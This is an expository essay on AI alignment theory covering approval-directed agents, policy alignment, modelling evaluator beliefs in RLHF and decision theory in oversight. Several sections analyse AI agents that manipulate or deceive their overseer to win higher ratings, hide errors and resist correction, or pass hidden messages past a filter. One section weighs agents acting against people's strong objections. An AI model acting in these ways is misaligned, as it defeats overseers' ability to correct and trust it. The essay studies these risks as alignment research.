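Christiano claims in the Arbital essay that approval-directed decisions are limited by whichever is less able, the agent or Hugh, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both. He gives the example of chess, where a player should make moves that are actually good, not just moves that Hugh thinks are good. In a position where sacrificing the queen wins in twelve moves, Hugh may see only the lost queen, even after long thought. If he would rate the sacrifice 0.1 and a quiet move 0.6, the agent plays the quiet move even though it has calculated the win. If the overseer is a grandmaster and the agent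 is weak, the agent's ability is the limit. The grandmaster would rate the sacrifice 1, but the agent cannot see why and predicts a rating of 0.1.

Hugh's ability here means what he could do with time and help, which may be far more than he can do at a glance. A forum comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains this with the chess program AlphaZero. Its neural network can suggest a move at once, but the program picks a different one after searching many possible continuations. Christiano wants a judgement like the one reached after the search.

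Hugh can also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play the program should examine next. He may not know that the queen sacrifice wins, but he can approve of examining what happens after it, and then the opponent's most dangerous reply. The program can find the win through a long series of such steps. Christiano counts it as an advantage that an agent made of parts Hugh oversees may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. The limit then applies to each small step rather than to the finished move. But Hugh no longer checks the move itself, so he relies on the steps leading to one he would want.

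A third way around the limit is to improve the overseer along with the agent. The agent can advise Hugh on his ratings or become the overseer of a more capable successor. Approval-directed agents are one kind of what Christiano calls act-based agents, which serve a user's short-term preferences. In his Arbital essay on act-based agents, he argues that the user needs to be only roughly as capable as the AI. A person who needs a few days to understand a decision that the AI made in seconds may be capable enough. In 2014 he was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, but he listed this question among his three biggest concerns.

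The agent may play worse than even the lesser of the two abilities would suggest. If Hugh would mistake one terrible move for a brilliant one, an agent that predicts his ratings well will find that move and play it. Hugh himself might play better, because he would never think of that move.

### Goal inference inside the agent

Predicting a rating can take a lot of planning. To predict how its overseer, Hugh, would rate a chess move after hours of analysis, an agent may have to do much of that analysis itself. It can also work out what Hugh is trying to achieve and use that to predict his ratings.

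Christiano develops this point in *Learn policies or goals?*, where he replies to three objections. The first is that a goal and a world model are often the simplest description of good behaviour, so learning goals should be easier than learning which actions to take. The second is that data about the world and about people's goals are plentiful, while ratings of individual decisions are expensive. The third is that the agent's decisions would never be better than the overseer's judgement.

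He answers the first objection by asking the reader to imagine having to earn an alien overseer's approval. One simple strategy is to watch how the aliens behave, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what they value, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can do the same. It may later find a better strategy, but in the long run it should earn at least about as much approval as this one would. The same reasoning answers the objection about data. The agent needs only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes she wants. It can learn what those outcomes are mostly by observing people.

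In the planting example, the agent may infer from the grower's past choices how much she values each harvest and how likely she thinks frost is. If someone then offers it the frost cover that guarantees a harvest worth 85, it can predict her rating and buy the cover, even though she has never rated one. This gives it much of a utility learner's ability to handle new options, but it still judges early planting by her estimate of the chance of frost rather than its own.

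Goal inference therefore does not answer the third objection. To answer it, Christiano would let the human consult another approval-directed agent, so that the two together can evaluate what the AI proposes. Inverse reinforcement learning would instead improve on human judgement by separating the rational part of human decisions from the mistakes, then combining the rational part with better beliefs and algorithms. Christiano finds this appealing but thinks it remains to be seen whether it can work.

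He concludes that goal inference and approval-seeking complement each other. An approval-directed agent can treat a learned utility function as an approximation and depart from it when it predicts that people would object to the results. For example, if the learned function leaves out the condition of the soil, an agent that foresees the grower's complaints has a reason to drop the plan, even if it is confident in the function. But it needs other evidence to foresee them, because if it predicts her ratings from the learned function alone, it will make the same mistake.

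Approval can also be easier to learn. Christiano describes a program he had written that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have used the model to pick a method or to decide when to ask him for more labels.

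### Mild failure, correction and few commitments

Christiano's case for accepting these limits rests largely on how such agents fail. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions only superficially, Christiano expects an agent trained on those ratings to behave half-heartedly, and he thinks someone would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may instead have a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If an approval-directed agent is smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence is wasted.

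In the Arbital essay on act-based agents, Christiano argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough for an agent to predict that a user will not approve of being killed. He adds that many slightly wrong interpretations of what the user wants still lead the agent to ask questions and avoid manipulation, and he expects this behaviour to lead it back to the right interpretation eventually.

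Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent predicting a human might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility. If the agent got their values or beliefs slightly wrong, the action it scored highest might kill the users. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a human would approve of, and that the question was how hard it would be for an AI to notice that. Goal inference makes Yudkowsky's worry more serious, because an agent that predicts ratings from a learned utility function already relies on that generalisation. The failure stays mild only if the agent can use other evidence about approval to override the generalisation.

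Correction looks simpler. *Abstract approval-direction* considers an agent that has strong instructions to turn off but believes it could serve its users better by continuing. If the user would rate shutting down more highly, the agent shuts down. In an assistance game, the robot defers less as it becomes more confident that its plan is good. Confidence does not have this effect on an approval-directed agent unless the overseer would accept it as a good enough reason to continue. Christiano admits that this does little to explain how an agent should reason about its own possible mistakes, since it leaves that problem to the overseer.

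The designer also need not settle in advance on a decision theory, a prior probability distribution, or a way of comparing infinite values or tiny probabilities, because the overseer can judge the actions that depend on these things when they come up. The agent still needs some prior to predict ratings, but Christiano argues that it will not try to make future AIs use that prior if the overseer would prefer another. The agent can change its own reasoning or its overseer, as long as the present overseer approves. An unwise overseer can therefore approve a change that removes the protection the overseer's approval provides.

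### Searching for actions that fool the rater

These benefits depend on whether the overseer would really want the highest-rated action. An agent that chooses from many actions by predicted rating may pick one that Hugh would overrate. Ryan Carey, another commenter on the act-based essay, similarly argued that if an agent samples from the actions humans typically take, the actions near good ones may also be good, but an agent that optimises over all actions can end up with an extreme one that nobody foresaw.

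One way to get a high rating is to change the overseer. A commenter on the 2014 essay asked whether an agent learning from examples would manipulate Hugh into giving it maximum approval. Christiano answered by separating the choice of action from the question of which Hugh does the rating. His argument needs four ratings, for which the following numbers will serve:

| Action | Rating by Hugh as he is | Rating by a manipulated Hugh |
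|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Manipulate Hugh | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises its next reward compares a rating of 0.8 for doing nothing with a rating of 1 for manipulating Hugh, so it manipulates him. Christiano's agent compares the two actions as rated by the same Hugh, though it may be unsure whether he will have been manipulated. If it puts the chance that it will manipulate him at h, doing nothing has an expected rating of 0.8 − 0.7h and manipulating him has one of 0.1 + 0.9h. Manipulating him has the higher expected rating only if h is above about 44%, so the agent has a reason to take whichever action it expects to take. Christiano relied more on two other protections: making each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and asking how Hugh would rate an action if it did not happen. A related approach, described in *MONA*, limits the agent's planning through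 training. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that it trains agents myopically while rewarding good long-term plans that people understand.

In Abram Demski's account of approval-direction, too, the present overseer evaluates the plan. A plan to brainwash the human scores badly because the human who rates it has not yet been brainwashed. But Steven Byrnes notes in *Act-based approval-directed agents* that an agent may need billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than any person could make. A learned substitute has to make them instead, and the agent may find plans on which the substitute and the person disagree.

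Some actions might mislead even the real Hugh when he reads about them. Christiano accepts in *Abstract approval-direction* that an agent trained on actual ratings will have an incentive to find actions that distort a person's judgement just by being seen. He notes that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, generalised the objection in 2022. He compares a child who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard with one who cares about working hard. The first child has a reason to look for behaviour that would deceive his mother, or even an imagined version of her. The second might notice that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in maths class and walk away. This child uses his judgement to compare a few plans, but doesn't search for the plan it would most overrate. Turner argues that an agent that cares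 about evaluations is like the first child, even if the evaluator is an idealised person whom it could never meet or bribe.

Turner thinks the problem is manageable when the agent has a small set of possible actions, but not when an action can be three paragraphs of English. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ strings of 200 words, and the overseer would have to judge soundly every one that a clever agent could find. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even for an evaluator somewhat smarter than the agent.

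Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, agreed that this was an important risk but did not think it justified abandoning such designs. People would also have to train the second child's values into an AI, and they could get them slightly wrong. A child who came to value challenging work might take ever harder courses and get worse grades. An AI meant to value diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds after being rewarded for a convincing one. A capable planner would then pursue the wrong value just as hard as Turner's other agent would pursue a high evaluation. Limiting the planner to two or three plans would not make it safe either, since something has to select those plans. Shah also thought that a flawed evaluator could still be good enough that the agent could not exploit its flaws.

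Turner replied that an agent with its own values may come across a plan that it overrates, but it wants to avoid such errors, whereas an agent that cares about evaluations seeks them out. Shah doubted that the distinction was so clear. He described an AI that makes diamonds and finds that it can save energy by allowing some impurities. It has to decide what still counts as a diamond, and its search for efficiency pushes it toward cases that its concept of a diamond handles badly.

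Shah also pressed Turner for a definition that would cover approval-directed agents but not the program Turner had sketched as a safer alternative. That program repeatedly modified a plan and kept the changes it predicted would yield more diamonds. Turner admitted he had not found a satisfactory definition, but argued that the difference lay partly in how training had shaped the two agents. An agent that people had rewarded for high evaluations would have learned tricks for getting them, and would come up with plans such as studying the evaluator. Shah answered that the comparison then depended on how both agents were trained, which Turner had not compared. Shah's reply seems right about the choice between the designs, because Turner showed how one can fail but not how to build the other reliably. Turner's objection still applies to an approval-directed agent that searches widely for the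 highest output of a fixed predictor.

### Approval for the agent's own reasoning

Christiano had anticipated part of this objection in the 2014 Arbital essay, where he proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed as well. The agent would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of its doing so, not because the calculation would help it get a high final rating. Hugh might give a high rating to a deceptive action that he failed to understand, but he would be much less likely to approve of a search for actions that deceive him, so the agent would not carry out that search.

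*Abstract approval-direction* contrasts two standards for an agent's internal decisions. Under the first, every internal decision serves the value V(a) of the final action a. Under the second, which Christiano prefers, each internal decision i has its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the possible steps by how good the overseer, Hugh, would consider them. The second standard cannot apply to every step, because working out whether Hugh would approve of a step itself takes many smaller steps. At the lowest level, a program moves data because that is its next instruction. Programmers can at most choose the instructions and rules of thumb so that Hugh would approve of the overall effect.

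Standard training methods make this difficult. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's internal steps according to their effect on its output. If the score depends only on the final action, training strengthens whatever internal steps lead to high ratings, including steps that Hugh would reject. Christiano recognises that crude rules linking the internal steps to the final action may bring back the first standard by accident. In *Concrete approval-directed agents* he asks whether user feedback could adjust internal processes directly, and says it is unclear how to analyse a system made of approval-directed parts. One critic thought the idea would only move Hugh's errors from judging actions to judging steps in the reasoning, since he can misjudge those too.

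The trainable version has a second defence, the challenger B, which can point out a deception to the operator. Christiano thinks this may work against a lie, because the operator can hear the rebuttal before deciding. It may not work against a threat, or against an attack on the operator's computer that registers approval before B can object. An earlier draft also passed the output of A and B through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. He removed the filter when he realised that A and B might communicate with it in hidden ways, and warned that this could be a bad sign.

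Byrnes thinks human pride shows how approval can guide reasoning as it happens. In *Act-based approval-directed agents*, he gives the example of a man who takes pride in his honesty because someone he greatly admires values honesty. The man could win that person's real approval later by tricking them into thinking him honest. But he imagines their disapproval while he is still considering the trick, and this immediately counts against it. He may still go ahead if other motives are strong enough. Byrnes takes the example as evidence that a powerful general intelligence can work this way, though he does not know how to build an AI that does so safely.

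## Whose beliefs decide when agent and overseer disagree

An agent that knows more than its overseer could act on its own beliefs or on the overseer's. In the usual approach to learning a utility function, the agent takes its values from people but relies on its own beliefs. Abram Demski argues against this in *Policy Alignment*. He says a perfectly rational person would want a robot helper to take the actions she prefers, and her preferences among actions depend on her beliefs as well as her values.

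As before, P_H and U_H are the person's probabilities and utilities, and P_A are the agent's probabilities. Let e be everything the agent knows when it chooses. Write R(e) = a for the statement that the robot takes action a when it knows e. A value learner that has learned U_H perfectly takes the action that maximises

Σ P_A(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s), summed over all states of the world s.

Under Demski's alternative, which he calls policy alignment, the agent takes the action that maximises

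Σ P_H(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s).

The value learner and the policy-aligned agent differ only in whose probabilities they act on. In the planting example, the value learner plants early because it puts the chance of frost at 20%. The policy-aligned agent plants late if the grower still puts the chance at 50% after considering that the agent disagrees.

Demski first called policy alignment "policy approval", but worried that people would confuse it with approval-directed agents. Both designs choose the same action if the overseer rates actions by expected utility, using her present beliefs. They can choose differently if the overseer will know more when she rates the action than she does now. In Christiano's bridge example, the agent expects Hugh to know whether the bridge will hold when he rates the crossing, so the agent's estimate of the danger determines the choice. Under policy alignment,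 the choice depends on Hugh's present estimate of the danger, given that the agent would cross knowing what it knows.

### Different beliefs and values behind the same choices

Demski's argument relies on a result by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, a person ranks statements about the world by how much she would like them to be true, including statements about her own actions. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the exact result. If her ranking satisfies certain axioms, some probability function P and utility function U represent it. The utility of a statement is then the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. But the same ranking also fits

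P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d) and U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d with ad − bc > 0 that keep every new probability positive and their total at 1. If c = 0, only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale change, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Otherwise the probabilities change too.

For example, suppose two growers, Anna and Beth, have not yet decided when to plant. Anna thinks frost is equally likely whichever date she chooses. Beth's numbers come from Anna's by setting a = 80/53, b = 0, c = 0.6/53 and d = 20/53:

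| Possibility | Anna's probability | Anna's utility | Beth's probability | Beth's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant early, no frost | 25% | 100 | 37.7% | 100 |
| Plant early, frost | 25% | 0 | 9.4% | 0 |
| Plant late, no frost | 25% | 60 | 26.4% | 85.7 |
| Plant late, frost | 25% | 60 | 26.4% | 85.7 |

Planting early is worth 50 to Anna, and planting late is worth 60. Beth thinks frost has a 20% chance if she plants early, so planting early is worth 80 to her and planting late is worth 85.7. Both plant late, and they agree about everything else they could rank in this example. Both would most like to hear that there will be no frost, then that they will plant late, then that they will plant early, and last that there will be frost.

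If an agent learns "utility alone" from Anna and combines it with its own 20% chance of frost, it plants early, because 80 is more than 60. If it learns from Beth instead, it plants late, because 80 is less than 85.7. The two growers' preferences are identical, so the agent can't learn which utilities to use from any amount of data about them. A policy-aligned agent doesn't need to know, because each grower's beliefs and utilities together lead it to plant late.

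Beth's beliefs are odd because she treats her own planting date as evidence about the weather. Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* shows the same oddity in a choice between two paths. When he changes the probabilities and utilities together, taking the left path becomes evidence that the right path is better, even though the left path remains the best choice. He calls this counterintuitive.

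A learner could rule Beth out by assuming that the planting date tells a grower nothing about frost. That assumption does not rule out the overseer described earlier who puts frost at 20% but cares far more about food in a frost year. She makes the same choices between planting plans as Anna, and she doesn't think the date tells her anything about frost.

Other versions of decision theory determine the probabilities more precisely because they use more preferences as data. According to Broome, they require a person to rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, including causally impossible gambles, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory avoids these gambles but leaves the probabilities partly undetermined, except when utilities have no upper or lower limit. A comment on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a LessWrong post, mentions another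 way to determine them: taking people's judgements about which of two events is more probable as basic data. The learner can ask Anna how likely she thinks frost is, and then rely on what she says as well as on what she prefers.

Rohin Shah, in his discussion with Demski, thought there must be a real difference between beliefs and values, and suggested that probabilities change with new information while an ideal utility function stays the same. This distinction doesn't help the learner tell Anna from Beth. Both would plant early if they learned there would be no frost, and a less certain forecast would change their minds at the same point. New information helps only if the learner can assume how it should affect someone's beliefs. If the weather records should convince any reasonable grower that the chance of frost is 20%, and Anna reads them and still plants late, the learner has some evidence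 that her values are the reason.

### Values that already contain beliefs

Economists have had a similar argument about governments. Under what they call the ex post approach, a government should respect what people want but need not share their beliefs about what is likely. The objection is that people's preferences about almost anything depend on their beliefs. Even a swim with friends, which might seem good in itself, is worth more or less to a person depending on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp and drown. Broome, who once argued for the ex post approach, considers this objection strong but not necessarily conclusive.

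The same is true of the grower's harvest. Her 60 for the late crop may include a guess about autumn prices or about how well the crop will keep. A value learner that replaces her estimate of frost with its own will still treat those other guesses as values unless it finds them. Broome suggests that only complete possible worlds may be free of this problem, because nothing about their consequences remains uncertain. But people rarely compare whole worlds, and Demski thinks they find it nearly impossible.

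Wei Dai, who also writes about decision theory, thought the merits of Demski's proposal depended on what probabilities are. If they are objective, for instance because they measure how real each possible world is, he would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they express how much he cares about each possible world, he might want the AI to learn and use his. He also doubted that his present probabilities contained much that an AI should adopt uncritically. Demski answered that a person's probabilities already allow for changing her mind when she hears a good argument, so an AI that uses them might search hard for such arguments. But he was not sure that a person's present beliefs should be fixed forever.

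The answer matters less for frost forecasts than for beliefs that can't be checked against a record. If frost follows about 20% of the time when the agent forecasts a 20% chance, the grower has a good reason to use those forecasts on either view of probability.

### A plan with no time to settle it

Demski's clearest case for using people's beliefs is a plan that the AI thinks will do a lot of good and people think will do a lot of harm. The AI has to decide before anyone can test who is right. The policy-aligned agent does not carry out the plan. The value learner does, even if it knows that people would strongly object, because it believes the plan best serves their values.

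Suppose the temperature drops suddenly at night and an agent concludes that spraying the young plants with water will save them, because water gives off heat as it freezes. The grower is sure that the ice will kill them. A value learner sprays, and it would probably be right, since fruit growers do protect crops this way. A policy-aligned agent would hold back and lose the harvest. But if the agent has misjudged the wind or the temperature, spraying can make the damage worse, and the value learner sprays just as confidently. Policy alignment protects people from such errors by the agent, but it also makes the agent follow people's beliefs when those are wrong.

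Demski accepts that one can question whether such a large disagreement would arise with no time left to resolve it. A value learner might set up safeguards beforehand, because people want a say in big decisions about their future. He doubts that it would go as far as turning itself into a policy-aligned agent, but he isn't certain.

A policy-aligned agent can still misjudge what people believe and value, though Demski considers this less dangerous than knowingly acting against their strong objections. He also thinks such an agent has an advantage when it needs correcting, because it can believe that its plan is good and still let people stop it if it thinks they would want this on principle. But the design doesn't guarantee that it will think so.

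Human beliefs are often poor, but Demski thinks this is only partly a problem. A person's probabilities include what she would conclude from new evidence, so an agent that uses them will mostly act as though it has learned a great deal. If she trusts a machine learning program more than herself, the agent can run the program and use its output. He admits that people's beliefs are probably also incoherent. If so, the agent has to decide which beliefs to treat as errors, just as a value learner has to decide which choices were mistakes.

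### The winning lottery ticket

Shah objected that policy alignment would waste the AI's knowledge. He argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy him the ticket, even if he would rather it didn't because he doesn't know that it knows them. He would prefer that the AI explain first, but it might have found the numbers through a simulation too complex to explain.

Demski replied that it depends on whether the person thinks the AI is well calibrated about lottery tickets, meaning that it is right about as often as its confidence implies. If she does, she will like the policy of buying tickets in such cases, and the AI will buy one. If she thinks it tends to be wrong about lotteries, she has no reason to want the ticket. He added that people don't want an AI to act in ways they have good reason to consider unreliable.

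Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2, the prize is 1,000,000, and the person gives probability t to the AI being right when it is sure of the winning numbers. Buying then has an expected value of 1,000,000t − 2, which is positive if t is above two in a million. She can think the AI is almost certainly deluded and still want it to buy the ticket. So policy alignment gives the same answer as Shah about the lottery unless the person has practically no trust in the AI.

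The result depends on how the action is described to her. If she considers buying one particular ticket and gives it a one in ten million chance of winning, the purchase looks like a loss of 1.9. If she considers the rule "buy a ticket whenever you are sure that it will win", the rule looks excellent. Demski's formula uses the second kind of description, because it evaluates what the agent does given what it knows. But what the agent knows may be a huge stream of data that no person could understand. Demski suggests that the agent could instead choose among shorter descriptions of its policy. He finds this unsatisfactory because people may also misunderstand a policy written as a computer program, and nobody has said what a correct description for them would be.

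Shah and Demski disagreed more deeply about what makes an AI aligned with someone. Shah would be happy with an AI that had the true utility function and perfectly accurate beliefs, even if it could not justify those beliefs to anyone. Demski answered that people would have no reason to trust it and might reasonably shut it down. For him, an aligned AI is one that people have good reason to trust. Shah agreed that this was a sensible practical aim, since builders can't count on getting either the beliefs or the utility function right. He generally favoured such approaches but remained unsure about the theory behind Demski's.

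### How much trust is enough

The frost forecast needs much more trust than the lottery ticket. Suppose the overseer gives probability q to the agent's forecast of 20% being the right one, and otherwise keeps to her own 50%. Her overall chance of frost is then

0.2q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.3q,

and planting early is worth 100 × (0.5 + 0.3q) = 50 + 30q to her. This is more than the 60 for planting late if q is above one third. The formula is the same as for the agent that was unsure whether its overseer had read the weather records, but there q was the agent's uncertainty about her, and here it is her trust in the agent.

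She should follow the agent's forecast even though she thinks it is probably wrong, because she has more to gain than to lose. If the agent is right, planting early gains 20 on average over planting late. If she is right, it loses 10. In general, the trust she needs is

(value of the safe option − value of the agent's choice on her beliefs) / (value of the agent's choice on its beliefs − value of that choice on her beliefs),

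or (60 − 50) / (80 − 50) here. If the agent had forecast a 35% chance of frost, planting early would be worth 65 on its estimate, and she would need to trust it with probability two thirds. A forecast of 5% would require only 22%. A more extreme forecast therefore needs less trust to change the decision, which is a reason to check whether the agent exaggerates.

If an approval-directed agent knows that q, the probability the overseer gives to its frost estimate being right, is above one third, it will plant early even though she would plant late on her own. Its world model then influences the choice to the extent that she trusts it, and she can base that trust on its record. Suppose q starts at 0.2, the chance of frost is the same every year, and either her estimate or the agent's is right. The agent puts the chance of a year without frost at 80% and she puts it at 50%, so such a year is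 1.6 times as likely on the agent's estimate as on hers. One year without frost raises q to 0.29, and a second raises it to 0.39, which is enough for the agent to plant early. If the first year brings frost instead, q falls to 0.09.

The agent could also try to raise q by explaining its forecast. Shah wondered how a policy-aligned AI could do better than people if it had to use their beliefs, and suggested that it might explain its plans until they approved. But he argued that the AI would then be aligned to something it can manipulate. If an explanation raises q from 0.3 to 0.4, the value of planting early rises from 59 to 62 and the decision changes, whether the explanation was sound or merely persuasive.

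The risk is smaller if the overseer rates the explanation by the beliefs she has before hearing it, as she would rate a plan to brainwash her. But she can still approve of a misleading argument if she can't tell beforehand that it is misleading. Demski pointed out that the AI can also help without changing anyone's mind, by searching far more plans than a person could and finding the best one by the overseer's own beliefs and values.

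One commenter on Demski's proposal preferred a compromise for practical use, in which the AI would optimise human utility using its own beliefs but ask for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from what people would approve. In the planting example, it would notice that the grower would plant late and ask her before planting early. This works only when there is time to ask, and someone has to decide how large a difference is too much.

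An agent's overseers may also disagree with each other. Suppose one grower thinks frost is 90% likely and another thinks it is 10% likely. They want to bet 10 against each other on the weather, at a fee of 1 each. Each expects to gain 7, so both want the agent to place the bet. But an agent that adds up their utilities and uses a single probability of frost will refuse, because the two together lose 2 whatever the weather. Broome describes a general theorem that if group preferences are coherent and follow the members' preferences whenever they all agree, then the members and the group must all assign the same probabilities. He shows that in Jeffrey's theory the proof needs strong extra assumptions.

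### Modelling what evaluators believe

When people train an AI by rating or comparing its behaviour, their feedback depends partly on what they think it did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the trainer treat such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw. If the trainer knows she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval shows that she wants it to grasp the ball.

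Their model describes behaviour by a list of features that matter to the evaluator. Let λᵢ be how strongly feature i is really present, εᵢ how strongly she believes it is, and Rᵢ how much she likes it. Then

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ.

Lang and Forré assume that the trainer knows the features, their true strengths and the evaluator's beliefs, and that the evaluator can state her feedback as an exact number. Only the Rᵢ are unknown, and the trainer can look for them by solving linear equations.

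In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Features she sees in the story | Her rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
| Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
| Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings together imply that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to her and moral lessons −1, so scariness is worth 1 and rule-breaking −2. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she will like any other story, if she cares only about these four features.

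The equations don't always have a single solution. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity consists of exactly those changes to the Rᵢ that leave all the feedback the same but alter the true value of some possible behaviour. The ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the lists that the evaluator believed she saw.

They illustrate the problem with a person who rates computer code and overlooks a security vulnerability. If she notices no vulnerabilities in the code she rates, her feedback contains no information about how much she dislikes them. A reward function that favours vulnerabilities then fits her ratings as well as the true one does. If the trainer adds code in which she does notice a vulnerability, her rating of it resolves the ambiguity. The code she misjudged no longer misleads the trainer, who knows that she missed the vulnerability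 in it.

The same method can separate beliefs from values in the planting example. Let m be the value of an early crop in a mild year and f its value after a frost. The overseer rated early planting at 50 when she believed the chance of frost was 50%, so 0.5m + 0.5f = 50. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If she then reads the weather records, lowers her estimate to 20% and rates early planting at 80, the trainer can add a second equation, 0.8m + 0.2f = 80. Together they give m = 100 and f = 0. But if the trainer wrongly thinks her first estimate was 40%, the equations give m = 110 and f = −40, and the trainer can't detect the mistake from the two ratings alone.

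Lang and Forré recognise that a trainer will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a more flexible model is sufficient if it can reproduce every combination of feedback and true values that the correct model allows, and if the feedback still leaves only one solution. Flexibility helps meet the first condition but can make the second harder to meet, because a more flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one.

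Another of their examples has a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator looks from below, so she can't always tell whether the hand is on the button when it presses. If the trainer assumes that she values mirror images of a scene equally, her feedback determines the reward function. Without this assumption, her feedback also fits reward functions that value mirror images differently.

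For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations to stand in for both the features and the evaluator's beliefs about them. They hope that human concepts will be simple combinations of the model's own. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing the idea to future research.

An evaluator may also be wrong about what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) studies how such mistakes affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on people's comparisons. Suppose a robot can take a short path along a cliff or a longer safe one. The short path is worth 10 if the robot keeps its footing and −100 if it falls, and the safe path is worth 5. An evaluator who expects the robot never to fall prefers the short path. But if the robot falls one time in ten, the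 short path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Her preference would teach the robot to take a risk it can't handle, even though her values are fine and she may know the path well.

Dandekar proposes a model of preferences that includes the evaluator's beliefs about the agent. The theory bounds the error in what the agent finally learns by how far those beliefs are from an ideal set. In simulations, it was often better for evaluators not to assume that the agent would act optimally.

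In a study with human participants, people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

Neither approach lets a trainer work out both beliefs and values from preferences alone. Lang and Forré's method recovers the values once the trainer has a good enough model of the beliefs. Dandekar's results suggest changing people's beliefs before they give feedback, which a trainer can do without working out what anyone values. This is easiest for beliefs about the agent's abilities, because the trainer can measure how often the robot falls and tell the evaluators. It is harder when the agent and the overseer make different forecasts and the trainer doesn't know which is right.

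## Whose decision theory governs the agent

An agent and its overseer can agree about the facts and the value of each outcome but still favour different actions because they follow different decision theories. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

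Agents who take one box usually find the million in it. But the contents are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement to the probability of the hidden state s, here the contents of the opaque box. If U(s, a) is the payoff of action a in state s, the expected utility of a is

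EDT: Σ P(s | a) × U(s, a)

CDT: Σ P(s) × U(s, a),

summed over the possible states. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its own choice as evidence about the box. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and two-boxing 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) uses the same probability for both actions, since neither can change what is in the box. If it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. Two-boxing comes out 1,000 ahead whatever probability it starts with.

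The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. An EDT agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that similar situations are fairly common, because employers predict whether employees are trustworthy and parents predict what their children intend, usually with better than random accuracy. An AI may be even easier to predict for someone who has its source code. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) is more sceptical. It challenges anyone who thinks the problem requires rethinking evidential approaches to describe a complete case and explain how a rational decision-maker could hold the necessary probabilities. A natural candidate for such a case is a set of copies of one program, each of which can learn something about the others from its own choice.

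Neither theory is obviously right. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues also describe a case that seems to count against EDT. A parasite makes its hosts unwell and fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Stroking the kitten is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but it is evidence of already having one. A simple EDT agent therefore refuses to stroke the kitten, while a CDT agent strokes it.

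### Two decision theories in one system

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asked what happens when an approval-directed agent faces a Newcomb-like problem. The overseer uses a decision theory to work out the rating, and the agent uses one to maximise its expected rating. Either may follow causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT).

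Oesterheld draws the situation as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's action A influences part of the world's history, and another part of that history influences A. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the agent's disposition influences both its choice and the prediction. The overseer sees the action and may make an observation O of the world. She may also have private information K about how to work out the rating, such as values that the agent's program has no way to express. The rating R depends on A, O and K. She bases it on the utility U of the whole history, using one of two formulas:

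EDT overseer: R = E[U | k, a, o]

CDT overseer: R = E[U | k, do(a), o].

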